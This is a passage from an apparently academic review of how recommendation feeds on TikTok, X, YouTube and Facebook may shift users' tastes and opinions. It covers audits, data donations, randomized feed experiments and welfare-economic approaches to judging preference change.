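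Auditors could then have other copies of the account skip the clips of arguments, to see how soon the feed stops showing them. This would matter to Ana, who wishes in week 1 that she watched fewer. She could easily cut back if the feed dropped the clips after two evenings of skipping, but she would need a good deal of self-control if it kept showing them for a month.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily a determined user can steer a feed. Its program learns by trial and error which actions bring TikTok's recommendations closest to a chosen topic and mood. It got TikTok to show twice as much negative content about mental health as in a control run. The program changes its tactics as it learns, but the researchers choose its goal, which stays fixed, as it does for any other simulated account. The result shows how far someone can steer a feed deliberately, which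 most users don't try to do.

Pressure doesn't prove that a feed changes anyone. Seven extra clips a night might give Ana a taste for arguments, bore her or leave her as she was. But in the loop, the feed affects her state only through the items it shows. If it showed her the same items in the same order as the baseline, her preferences would develop the same way under both. An audit that found no difference in exposure would therefore be good evidence against an induced shift relative to that baseline.

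That evidence would be only as reliable as its categories and the policy that simulates Ana. Two feeds can show the same number of argument clips even if one picks far more gripping ones. The policy must also match how Ana really behaves, including on nights when she is tired or curious about a cousin's diet. Researchers can learn that only from records of real users.

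## What donated user data can and cannot show

Donated data includes files that users export and logs from tracking tools. It comes from people whose tastes may change during the recording, unlike those of a simulated account. But researchers have to infer those tastes from what people saw and did, and different tastes can produce the same record.

### What the files contain

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds on them. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) used such files from 347 TikTok users. Each file lists the address of each video and when it started, along with the user's likes, shares, searches, follows and comments. The files don't link comments to videos, and two months of likes were missing from every file in the study. iPhone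 in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) notes that TikTok's files also lack watch time and "Not Interested" taps.

Researchers estimate watch time from the gaps between the start times of consecutive videos. If one video starts at 21:00:00 and the next at 21:00:12, the donor watched the first for up to twelve seconds. Zannettou and colleagues treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks in viewing. They also looked up each video's length and description online, but couldn't find this information for about 17% of the videos, mostly because someone had deleted them or made them private.

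Logging tools differ in how much they capture.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok export | Videos played, start times, likes, shares, searches, follows | Watch time, "Not Interested" taps |
| Browsing panel | Address and time of every page visited, on any site | Recommendations the user didn't open, use of phone apps |
| Browser extension | Pages visited, and the recommendations shown on them | Use of phone apps and other browsers |
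| Phone recorder | Images, sound and every action | Anything the user does on other devices |

TikTok plays one video at a time, so its viewing history includes the videos a user skipped. YouTube shows a whole page of suggestions, but a log of visited pages includes only the videos the user opened. None of these sources contains the platform's ranking scores or the user's reasons for watching, such as Ana's wish to check the diet claims.

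More detailed data usually covers fewer people. The phone recorder used for *PersonaAct*, for example, covered 1,719 videos watched by two users. Platforms, however, have detailed data on many people. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou that include taps on "Do not recommend", and about 29% of the users had given negative feedback on at least one video. A data export that omits these taps lacks the clearest sign that a user didn't want a video.

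### What TikTok donors watched

The donors in Zannettou and colleagues' study watched 9.2 million videos between July 2020 and February 2022. The researchers lined up the viewing histories by each donor's day of use instead of by calendar date. Average daily viewing time rose from 29 minutes on the first day to about 50 after 120 days. The share of videos that donors liked also rose, from 6% to 12% for accounts they didn't follow and from 12% to 18% for accounts they did. But the share they watched to the end stayed at around 45%.

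The researchers had expected the share of videos people finished to grow as TikTok learned their interests. They suggest that finishing may be hard to predict, or that TikTok may deliberately mix in videos people will skip because this keeps them scrolling. They also mention that donors could have become pickier, in which case a flat finishing rate could hide an improving feed. The longer hours are consistent with all three views of feeds.

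In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of the feed was personalized. They took the first 1,000 videos from 220 of the same donors and checked each one for links to what the donor had done before. A video counted as personalized if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos and the donor had liked or finished that earlier video. A little over half of the videos passed this test. To estimate how many would pass by chance, the researchers shuffled videos between donors, and 20% still passed. For five bots that behaved at random, 31% passed. Allowing for the 20%, the researchers attribute between 30% and 50% of videos to personalization.

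This range measures how much the feed overlaps with past behaviour. If TikTok had created a donor's interest in boxing, every later boxing video would still count as serving that interest. The researchers also conclude that likes and follows drive personalization most, because the quarter of donors with the most personalized feeds liked 14% of their videos, while the quarter with the least personalized feeds liked 3%. Part of that gap follows from the method, because each like creates new ways for later videos to count as personalized.

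In 2025, the Washington Post ran a larger project that analyzed 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 American users, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* (2025). For each video on a topic, the Post compared how many of the previous 50 and next 50 videos were on that topic, separately for videos that users finished and videos they skipped. Undoing the effect of one finished video took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health.

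TikTok's spokesperson called the method incomplete. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post, suggests that mental health videos may stay in people's feeds because people want them only sometimes. Someone who skips one video about ADHD and finishes the next gives TikTok a reason to keep showing more. Amy Russell, one of the donors, was diagnosed after learning about ADHD on TikTok and is glad of it, but she can't get the videos off her feed. Her story fits a feed that responds slowly when a user has had enough of a topic. It isn't a case of a feed changing what someone wants, since she wants fewer of these videos and more cat videos.

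*When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that light users in the Post's project went from 32 to 71 minutes a day within five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours.

In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used an AI model that processes images and sound to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 topics. The videos came from the viewing histories of 100 donors, each covering 170 to 450 days. On a typical day, a donor spent about half their viewing time on their top five topics, but roughly four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, a donor's top five topics took up only 22% of their viewing time.

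Most donors' top topics by watch time change from one day to the next. This is probably because a day of watch time is a noisy measure of preferences, not because the preferences themselves change daily. With about 330 videos a day spread over some 50 topics, a few long ones could put a topic in the top five.

Masood and colleagues also found that, over time, donors' feeds moved towards less popular videos and donors spent longer on the app. They believe TikTok was learning its users' tastes and finding niche videos to suit them. But the trend would look the same if months of viewing had given donors more specialized tastes.

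### Two explanations for one record

Suppose a donor named Tom gets 10 political videos in week 1 and finishes 3. In week 10 he gets 50 and finishes 30. If he had kept finishing 30% of them, the extra exposure alone would have brought him to 15. It is difficult to explain why his finishing rate doubled to 60%.

Suppose that in week 1 Tom finishes 70% of the political videos about his own town and 20% of those about party quarrels. His feed contains two videos about the town and eight about quarrels, so on average he finishes 1.4 + 1.6 = 3 of the ten. Two different things could have happened by week 10.

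- *His tastes stay fixed and the matching improves.* TikTok has learned what Tom likes and shows him 40 town videos and 10 quarrels. He finishes 28 + 2 = 30.
- *His tastes change and the matching stays the same.* One political video in five is still about his town, so he gets 10 of those and 40 quarrels. He finishes 70% of the town videos as before, but he has come to enjoy quarrels and now finishes 57.5% of them. That makes 7 + 23 = 30.

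A researcher who has the video addresses can sort the videos by subject and see which mix Tom got. That helps, but the same question then comes up within each subject. If the record shows 40 quarrels with 23 finished, Tom may have come to like quarrels, or TikTok may have found him quarrels with funnier presenters. In symbols, his finishing rate in week t is

qₜ = Σ mₜ(k) × vₜ(k)

where k runs over the kinds of video, mₜ(k) is the share of his political videos that are of kind k, and vₜ(k) is the rate at which he finishes that kind. Finer categories reveal more about the matching, but each v still depends both on Tom's tastes and on which videos of that kind TikTok picks. Categories of one video each would remove this ambiguity, but a feed rarely shows someone the same video in week 1 and again in week 10. Even then, v would measure finishing, which can rise because Tom is more tired in the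 evenings.

### Adding probes and shocks

Researchers can remove TikTok's choice of videos from the comparison by using *probe items*, a fixed set of videos that they choose themselves. Suppose that in week 1 and again in week 10, they show Tom 20 political videos in the week-1 mix, four about his town and 16 quarrels, and ask which ones he would like in his feed. If Tom picks videos at the same rates as he finishes them, he picks 2.8 town videos and 3.2 quarrels in week 1, or 6 in total. In week 10, he picks 6 again if his tastes are fixed, and 12 (2.8 town videos and 9.2 quarrels) if they have changed.

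An outside shock to the feed can also show whether better matching raised Tom's finishing rate. Suppose a fault at TikTok returns his political videos to the week-1 mix for a few days. If better matching was the cause, the rate should drop at once.

| Evidence in week 10 | Fixed tastes, better matching | Changed tastes, same matching |
|---|---|---|
| Donated record | Finishes 30 of 50 | Finishes 30 of 50 |
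| Probe items | Picks 6 of 20 | Picks 12 of 20 |
| Return to the week-1 mix | Finishes 30% | Finishes 60% |

None of the donation projects above used probe items. These items would need careful design, because Tom may be bored by a video he has already rated, or like it more because it is familiar. Researchers could prepare two comparable sets and have half the participants start with one and half with the other. They could also put some of Tom's picks into his actual feed, so that he has a reason to answer truthfully.

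A useful shock has to be unrelated to Tom's tastes and to other events at the time. If TikTok makes a change for everyone on the same day, its effects are hard to separate from those of that week's news, because no users are left unaffected for comparison.

Masood and colleagues had participants watch their own TikTok feeds for two ten-minute sessions, and in one of them a browser extension secretly hid some of the videos. In the online group where it hid 30%, the average engagement rating fell from 5.26 to 4.79 on a seven-point scale. Hiding 5% made no detectable difference. So researchers can alter a real feed without the platform's help. They can learn little about lasting tastes from ratings of a ten-minute session, but they could run the same tool for weeks alongside a set of probes.

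Probes and shocks can show that Tom's tastes changed, but researchers still need to compare him with people on a baseline feed to show that TikTok caused the change.

A logging tool can at least record what the baseline feed would have contained. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the paired ranked and chronological timelines from Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit. Among 376 participants, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. This compares exposure directly for real people, but each pair of feeds belongs to one person with one history, so it can't show what she would have come to want after ten weeks on the chronological version.

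### Evidence of wants from outside the feed

Researchers can also link viewing records to signs of what people wanted elsewhere or earlier. Before their experiment with counterfactual bots, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues studied a Nielsen panel that logged desktop browsing from 2016 to 2019 (*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, 2020). The panel included 309,813 Americans who had visited YouTube.

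People who mainly watched far-right news on YouTube were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right sites elsewhere. About 41% of views of far-right videos followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, and 36% followed another YouTube video. Far-right videos were no more common late in a session than early on. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with users simply preferring this content.

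The session data count against the idea that the recommender radicalizes people within an evening. They are less informative about slow change, since 80% of sessions consisted of a single video. The overlap with other sites is also ambiguous, because a taste acquired on YouTube could later lead someone to those sites. Researchers would have to check whether the YouTube viewing or the visits to those sites came first.

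Another result from the panel has the same ambiguity as Tom's record. People who watched at least four far-right videos in one session later increased their viewing of such videos by about 30 seconds a day relative to similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. The binge might have strengthened their interest, or a growing interest might have led to the binge. Hosseinmardi and colleagues warn against interpreting the difference as causal.

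*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,181 Americans who used a browser extension in the second half of 2020. The extension logged the YouTube videos they opened and the recommendations beside them, about 18 per video. In late 2018, before the logged viewing, 851 of them had answered questions measuring hostility towards women and resentment of Black Americans.

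Participants' earlier answers predicted what they later watched. Chen and colleagues studied "alternative" channels, which they define as channels that present discredited views as if they were merely marginalized. Their model predicts that people with the lowest hostile sexism scores watch these channels for 0.4 minutes a week and people with the highest scores watch for 383 minutes. People who subscribed to at least one of these channels accounted for 93% of the channels' video views.

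Because the extension logged recommendations, Chen and colleagues could also count "rabbit hole" visits, in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and subscribed to no channels of that type. These made up 0.01% of video visits and came from 3% of participants.

So the hostility came before this viewing, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube's recommendations could have increased people's resentment before the 2018 survey, when YouTube had not yet changed its algorithm. They asked the same questions again in 2020, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism. People therefore largely kept their places relative to one another, but the correlations would be just as high if everyone had become more resentful by the same amount. The questions also concern attitudes, so they can't show whether people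 came to want different videos. A survey would have to ask about the videos themselves, before and after, to show that.

### Who donates

Chen and colleagues invited people from three groups to install the extension. About 39% of the nationally representative group installed it, compared with 31% of the frequent YouTube users and fewer than 10% of the people chosen for their high resentment. Some of the others couldn't install it because it worked only in Chrome and Firefox. After weighting, Democrats made up 51% of those who installed it, compared with 37% of everyone surveyed.

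Weighting can correct the proportion of resentful people in the sample, but those who installed the extension may still differ from those who didn't. Suppose that 5% of resentful people who installed it fall into a rabbit hole, compared with 15% of those who didn't. If one in ten resentful people installs the extension, the true rate in this group is 14%, almost three times what the study would measure. Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound.

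Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at Americans, but 52% of their donors lived in Africa, perhaps because a payment of up to $20 is worth more there. This probably matters little for their finding that viewing time grows, since it grew in every region. They also accepted only active users with at least three months of history, which could matter much more because it excluded everyone who had given up TikTok. In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, each watches for 30 minutes a day at first. Four months later, 60 of them watch for 50 minutes and 40 have quit. A study of the remaining users would find a rise of 20 minutes, although the average change among all 100 is zero.

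Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* describes the Post's data as reader submissions. People who volunteer for a newspaper's investigation of TikTok may be unusually bothered by their feeds, so the sample could exaggerate how hard it is to get rid of a topic.

Asking for consent field by field seems to have lost Zannettou and colleagues little data. Donors had to share only their viewing history, and at least 95% of them also shared each of the other fields, most of which earned them an extra dollar. The money also attracted cheating, and the researchers caught 31 duplicate or nearly duplicate donations.

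Consent can distort a logging study more than a study of exported data, because participants know about the tool while they browse. *Exposed* (2025) describes the polling company YouGov's browsing panel, whose members can pause or uninstall the tracker. If people pause it before watching something they are ashamed of, the record will lack much of the watching that the impulse view is about. An export is less vulnerable to this because most donors did their watching before they heard of the study.

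With records, researchers also don't have to rely on people's memory of what they watched, which is often poor. But a survey that asks people what they used to want does rely on memory. The share of arguments among Ana's advance choices rose from two in ten to six in ten. If she now believes it was always about five in ten, a survey that asks her only in week 10 will show a shift of one choice instead of four. Someone who blames TikTok for her habits might make the opposite mistake and remember her earlier tastes as better than they were. Researchers can avoid both errors by asking people in week 1 what they want.

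## What experiments on real users show about lasting change

An experiment can randomly assign several thousand real users to a personalized feed or a baseline. The two groups start with about the same tastes and live through the same news, so a later difference in their tastes is an estimate of the average induced shift. Simulated accounts and data donors don't allow this comparison, because the accounts have no tastes that could change and the donors have no baseline group.

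Experiments have to assign feeds at random because people who choose different feeds differ to begin with. Gauthier and colleagues found that 24% of participants in their 2023 experiment on X were using the chronological feed before it began. These people were older than the rest, used X more often and were more likely to have a college degree (63% versus 56%). Any of these differences could explain a gap in opinions between the two groups.

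Individual users can still change much more than the average does. If a feed leads half of its users to pick two more argument clips a week and the other half to pick two fewer, the average shift is zero.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to the For You feed or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and returning for a second survey, which 4,965 people completed. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 had been using For You, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

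The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the political questions mean more conservative answers, and differences in brackets are small enough to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | (−0.06) |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | (+0.04) |
| Opposition to the criminal investigations of Donald Trump | +0.08 | (0.00) |
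| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | (+0.01) |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | (+0.02) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | (0.00) | (0.00) |
| Low wellbeing | (+0.03) | (+0.01) |

The algorithm changed people's opinions on current issues, but it did not change their party loyalty or *affective polarization* (hostility towards the opposing party).

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small for one person. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average participant who switched to For You ended up more conservative than about 55% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Answers to some individual questions shifted more visibly. Of those who switched, 25% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed, and 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33%. The changes seem to have occurred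 mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. A small sample can't explain this, because this comparison included three times as many people and would very probably have detected a shift of 0.12 in the other direction.

### The accounts people kept

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, For You showed 27% more posts by political activists, about 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts by news organizations. People new to For You then started following some of the activists. Among the 556 participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who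 switched to For You followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so someone who later turns the algorithm off will still see them.

As a result, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on For You than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 points. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, note that the accounts that post most often are the most visible in a chronological feed, so following a few prolific activists could be enough to change one.

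Gauthier and colleagues don't calculate how much of the shift in opinion the new follows explain, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For every 100 people who switched to For You, about 3.7 more followed a conservative account, 5.5 more objected to the Trump investigations and 7.4 more had a negative view of the Ukrainian president. Even if each extra follower changed their mind on both questions, that would account for two-thirds of the first shift and half of the second. This count misses any conservative accounts added by people who already followed one. The rest of the shift could have come from posts that For You showed people from accounts they never followed.

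The accounts participants followed are more convincing as an explanation of why switching the algorithm off did not change opinions. In the feeds participants were using at the end, switching the algorithm on had raised the share of conservative content by 0.35 standard deviations, while switching it off had not significantly changed that share. The group whose opinions did not change had therefore kept seeing roughly as much conservative content as before. Only 599 participants supplied these data.

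The two groups may also react differently. Someone who chose a chronological feed may care more about control, for example, and respond more strongly when the feed changes. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits and got the same result, but they concede that they couldn't adjust for personality.

### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier and larger experiment, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. The experiment tested only the switch away from the algorithm, by moving consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language.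 Over three months, their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change.

That is roughly what we would expect if feeds satisfy existing wants. But the participants had used algorithmic feeds before the experiment began, and they kept the friends and accounts they had gathered there. If those feeds had caused a lasting change in them years earlier, the result would have been the same.

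The baseline also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made a series of temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm altered to limit misinformation. The ordinary algorithm might have compared less well on untrustworthy content.

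### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Researchers can also leave the algorithm on and re-rank its output. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in summer 2024, using a browser extension with 1,256 American users (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that had at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

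After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect from the extension, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

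Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on this kind of hostility, but the two results are compatible. They compared the For You and Following feeds, which differ in many ways, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest of these experiments, from September 2024 to February 2025. About 30% of the 9,386 participants were controls whose feeds stayed the same. For the rest, an extension re-ranked Facebook, Reddit and X together, using one of five rankings. Two favoured posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that went against political stereotypes. The fifth added news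 from 95 outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Polarization was one of ten outcomes the researchers had registered in advance, and the reduction was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The result is more believable than this suggests because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar.

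Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. So a feed can make people a little less hostile to their opponents while giving them a slightly worse experience. Well-being didn't detectably change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

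The small shifts caused by re-ranking may level off early rather than add up. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, one week of re-ranking moved feelings by about two degrees. At that rate, several months would move them by thirty degrees or more, but Stray and colleagues found a shift of 1.5 degrees in their longer experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the posts, platforms and measures all differed, and the extension couldn't reach people's phones. Stray and colleagues also suspect that their participants had finished adjusting.

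Very short experiments have found even less effect. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested YouTube-style recommendations and found that brief exposure to a filter bubble had limited polarizing effects. Stray and colleagues, who cite this work, warn that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones.

Bluesky lets users choose feeds built by outsiders, so researchers could write entire feeds themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady that covered the eight weeks around the 2024 election. About 2,000 users received an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one that reduced the influence of politically extreme accounts. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling?* explains that the third feed did this without evaluating the content of posts. The engagement-based feed increased political content and moral outrage, and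 made users worse at perceiving social norms. If Ana's feed had that effect, she might come to think that most people enjoy quarrelling in public. Her beliefs would have changed, though she could still prefer recipes.

### After the treatment ends

Researchers have hardly tested whether any of these shifts outlast the feed that caused them. Gauthier and colleagues ran their second survey while participants were still being paid to stay on their assigned feeds. Stray and colleagues ran their last survey in January 2025, while the extension was still running. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended and found that the difference in warmth remained.

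Piccardi and colleagues' results on emotions were less clear. During the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale shown in the feed. The researchers found no effect on emotions in the later survey and conclude that the effect was probably short-lived. But participants in that survey had to recall how often they had felt each emotion over the previous week, so it may have missed the effect.

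Nobody in the X experiment made the return to a chronological feed that the Nature Asia press release describes. The people whose opinions shifted were still using For You when they answered, and the people who left For You had started there. Seven weeks away from the algorithm didn't undo whatever effect it had already had on those who left, but it may have had none, since nobody had measured their opinions before they first used it.

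Celia Díaz Catalán, one of the outside researchers whom Science Media Centre Spain (2026) asked about the experiment, says it is unknown whether the effect lasts, grows or fades. She adds that the study doesn't cover people new to X. New users would be especially informative because the platform can't yet have shaped their tastes.

A third stage would test whether the change lasts. Suppose that after seven weeks on For You, a group's opinions have moved by 0.12 standard deviations, and the researchers then put everyone on the chronological feed for another seven weeks. A random half keep all the accounts they follow, and the other half agree to unfollow the ones they added during the experiment. If the first half are still at 0.12 and the second half have fallen to 0.04, the new follows sustain two-thirds of the shift. If both halves are still at 0.12, the shift persists without the algorithm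 or the new follows. If both are back at zero, the shift depended on continued use of the algorithmic feed.

The same test would matter for Ana's taste for arguments. If it faded a month after the clips stopped, she could undo the change by switching feeds, but if it stayed, a new setting would not reverse it.

### Opinions are not wants

These experiments measured opinions, feelings, beliefs and time spent. None of the papers reports asking people what they would like their feeds to show, both before and after the experiment.

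The new follows on X come closest to measuring what users want, because following an account is a standing request for its posts. Some evidence suggests that these requests reflect what people care about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in autumn 2024. They asked them about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and scored the posts in both of their feeds for the same values. Posts from followed accounts tended to match a user's stated values, while posts that X amplified tended to go against them.

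Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch to replies, which were only 6.8% of interactions. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Epstein says that people often reply to posts that conflict with their values and that the algorithm seems to learn disproportionately from these replies. This supports the view that feeds serve impulses, but the evidence is observational because the researchers didn't assign anyone to a feed. They also measured values only once, so they can't say whether X had changed those values.

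Even a deliberate follow is as ambiguous as a donated viewing record. For You may have shown people activists they would have liked all along, or weeks of such posts may have given them a new taste. The group that stayed on the chronological feed had fewer chances to come across these accounts, so a difference in follows can't tell us which explanation is right. Researchers could test this with probe items by showing both groups the same twenty unfamiliar accounts at the end of the experiment and letting them follow any they liked. If both groups chose conservative activists equally often, For You had probably only helped people find accounts they would have liked anyway.

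### What creators learn to make

Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds miss any effect ranking has on the whole platform. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages and that people who post learn which ones spread, which gradually changes what is available. Both groups in an experiment see posts by the same creators, so comparing the groups does not capture this effect.

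Suppose that before X ranked anything, 2 in every 20 posts from the accounts Ana follows were quarrels. The ranked feed gave quarrels a bigger audience, creators noticed, and now 5 in 20 are. For You raises the number to 7. An experiment that moves Ana to the chronological feed will find that the algorithm adds 7 − 5 = 2 quarrels. Compared with a platform that had never ranked posts, she sees 7 − 2 = 5 more. If S(π) stands for the posts that creators supply when everyone has feed π, the experiment estimates

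θₜ(π, S(π)) − θₜ(π₀, S(π))

while the effect of the platform's having chosen π over π₀ is

θₜ(π, S(π)) − θₜ(π₀, S(π₀))

Ranking still affects the chronological group in the first comparison, so an experiment could find no difference between two feeds even if ranking had changed the tastes of everyone in both groups.

Munger makes a similar criticism of the Meta experiments. His model of supply and demand predicts that audience feedback on producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and he regards the search for effects on individual users as a holdover from the era of broadcasting. Nobody has measured the two effects side by side. Clementson's article is also a commentary, but if it is right, it would explain how weak short-term persuasion could coexist with serious damage to the supply of information.

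The omission can also make an improvement look too small. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to post more constructively. They also point to experiments in which less polarized users later liked and shared less polarizing posts.

To measure such effects, a platform would have to assign feeds to whole communities. It could change the ranking in some countries or language groups, leave it unchanged in others, and track what creators post as well as what users choose. Creators with an international audience would make the comparison less clear, since they would still be posting partly for people on the old feed.

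## How welfare economics judges a change that alters the person's tastes

Suppose an experiment proved that Ana's feed had shifted her tastes from recipes to arguments. We still wouldn't know whether to welcome the change, because she is worse off by her tastes in week 1 but better off by her tastes in week 10.

Welfare economists normally judge whether a person is better off by asking which situation the person prefers. But if Ana prefers feed A after living with A, and feed B after living with B, we can't use her preferences to determine which is better. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this problem to measuring a table with a rod that changes length along with the table. He thinks this is why economists have held on to the assumption that tastes are fixed, as Stigler and Becker did.

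von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, gives the example of health care. By his account, the British, the Germans and the Swiss all complain about their own system, and all would vote by a large majority to keep it. A reformer who followed those votes would leave every country as it is. A regulator who let Ana's current tastes decide would likewise approve whatever her feed had already done to her.

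### Judging by the tastes before and after

Economists have worried about this problem since at least the 1950s, when John Harsanyi wrote about the welfare economics of variable tastes. One cautious approach is to compare the situations before and after the change twice, once by the old tastes and once by the new, and to reach a verdict only if both comparisons agree.

Dixit and Norman's *Advertising and Welfare* (1978) applied both standards to advertising that changes what people want. Bagwell's *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) sets out their calculation. In an invented example, a film service sells a customer 100 films a year at €10 each, and streaming one more film costs it nothing. The service then spends €60 on a campaign that makes her keener on films. It raises the price to €10.40, and she buys 104.

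By her old tastes, the four extra films are worth €9.80 each on average. By her new tastes, they are worth €10.60.

| Change | By her old tastes | By her new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| She pays more for the first 100 films | −€40.00 | −€40.00 |
| Value of four extra films, minus their price | −€2.40 | +€0.80 |
| The service takes in more money | +€81.60 | +€81.60 |
| The campaign costs money | −€60.00 | −€60.00 |
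| Total | −€20.80 | −€17.60 |

The service makes an extra €21.60, so it has every reason to run the campaign. But the customer loses more than the service gains, whichever tastes we use. Dixit and Norman show that for a small amount of advertising that raises the price, both totals are close to

change in profit − (units sold before × rise in price)

which here is €21.60 − €40, or −€18.40. The €40 only moves from the customer to the service, but the service counts it as a gain. A free feed has no price to raise, though showing more advertisements per hour would have a similar effect.

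The calculation leaves out any extra enjoyment of the first 100 films. With her new tastes, the customer would pay 80 cents more for each. Counting that would add €80 and turn the loss of €17.60 into a gain of €62.40. Economists who think advertising can make a product more enjoyable, for instance by giving it prestige, would count it. Dixit and Norman don't, because they always judge both situations by the same tastes. In *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on their article, Shapiro (1980) adds that their result doesn't extend to several customers. Advertising may then bring films to the people who now value them most, and the calculation leaves out that gain.

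Sometimes the verdict is the same under the person's old tastes and her new ones. Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes two traders who exchange two goods. One uses up some of his own goods to make the other want what he sells, and gets such a good price that he ends up with more of both. Since the total hasn't grown, the other trader has less of both, which makes her worse off by either set of tastes.

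In 1974 Herbert Gintis raised a different problem, which Albert and Hahnel restate in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*. People can learn to want what is easy to get. When they do, the fact that a market supplies what they want is weak evidence that it serves them well, though economists usually count it in the market's favour. Likewise, a feed that satisfies tastes it helped to form may not be serving its users well.

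Albert and Hahnel's model adds up a person's satisfaction over her whole life, judging each period by the tastes she has at the time. Like Carroll and colleagues' real-time reward, it favours changes that make her easier to satisfy. Albert and Hahnel assume that she makes the choices herself and knows how they will change her, whereas a feed's users usually don't choose what they are shown or know how it will change them.

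None of these approaches settles the case in which Ana prefers A after living with A, and B after living with B.

### Comparing by small steps

Von Weizsäcker proposes comparing A and B by the route between them. Ana might refuse to move directly from A to B but get there through a series of smaller changes, each of which she would welcome at the time. If no such series leads from B back to A, we have a reason to rank B higher without comparing her satisfaction under one set of tastes with her satisfaction under another.

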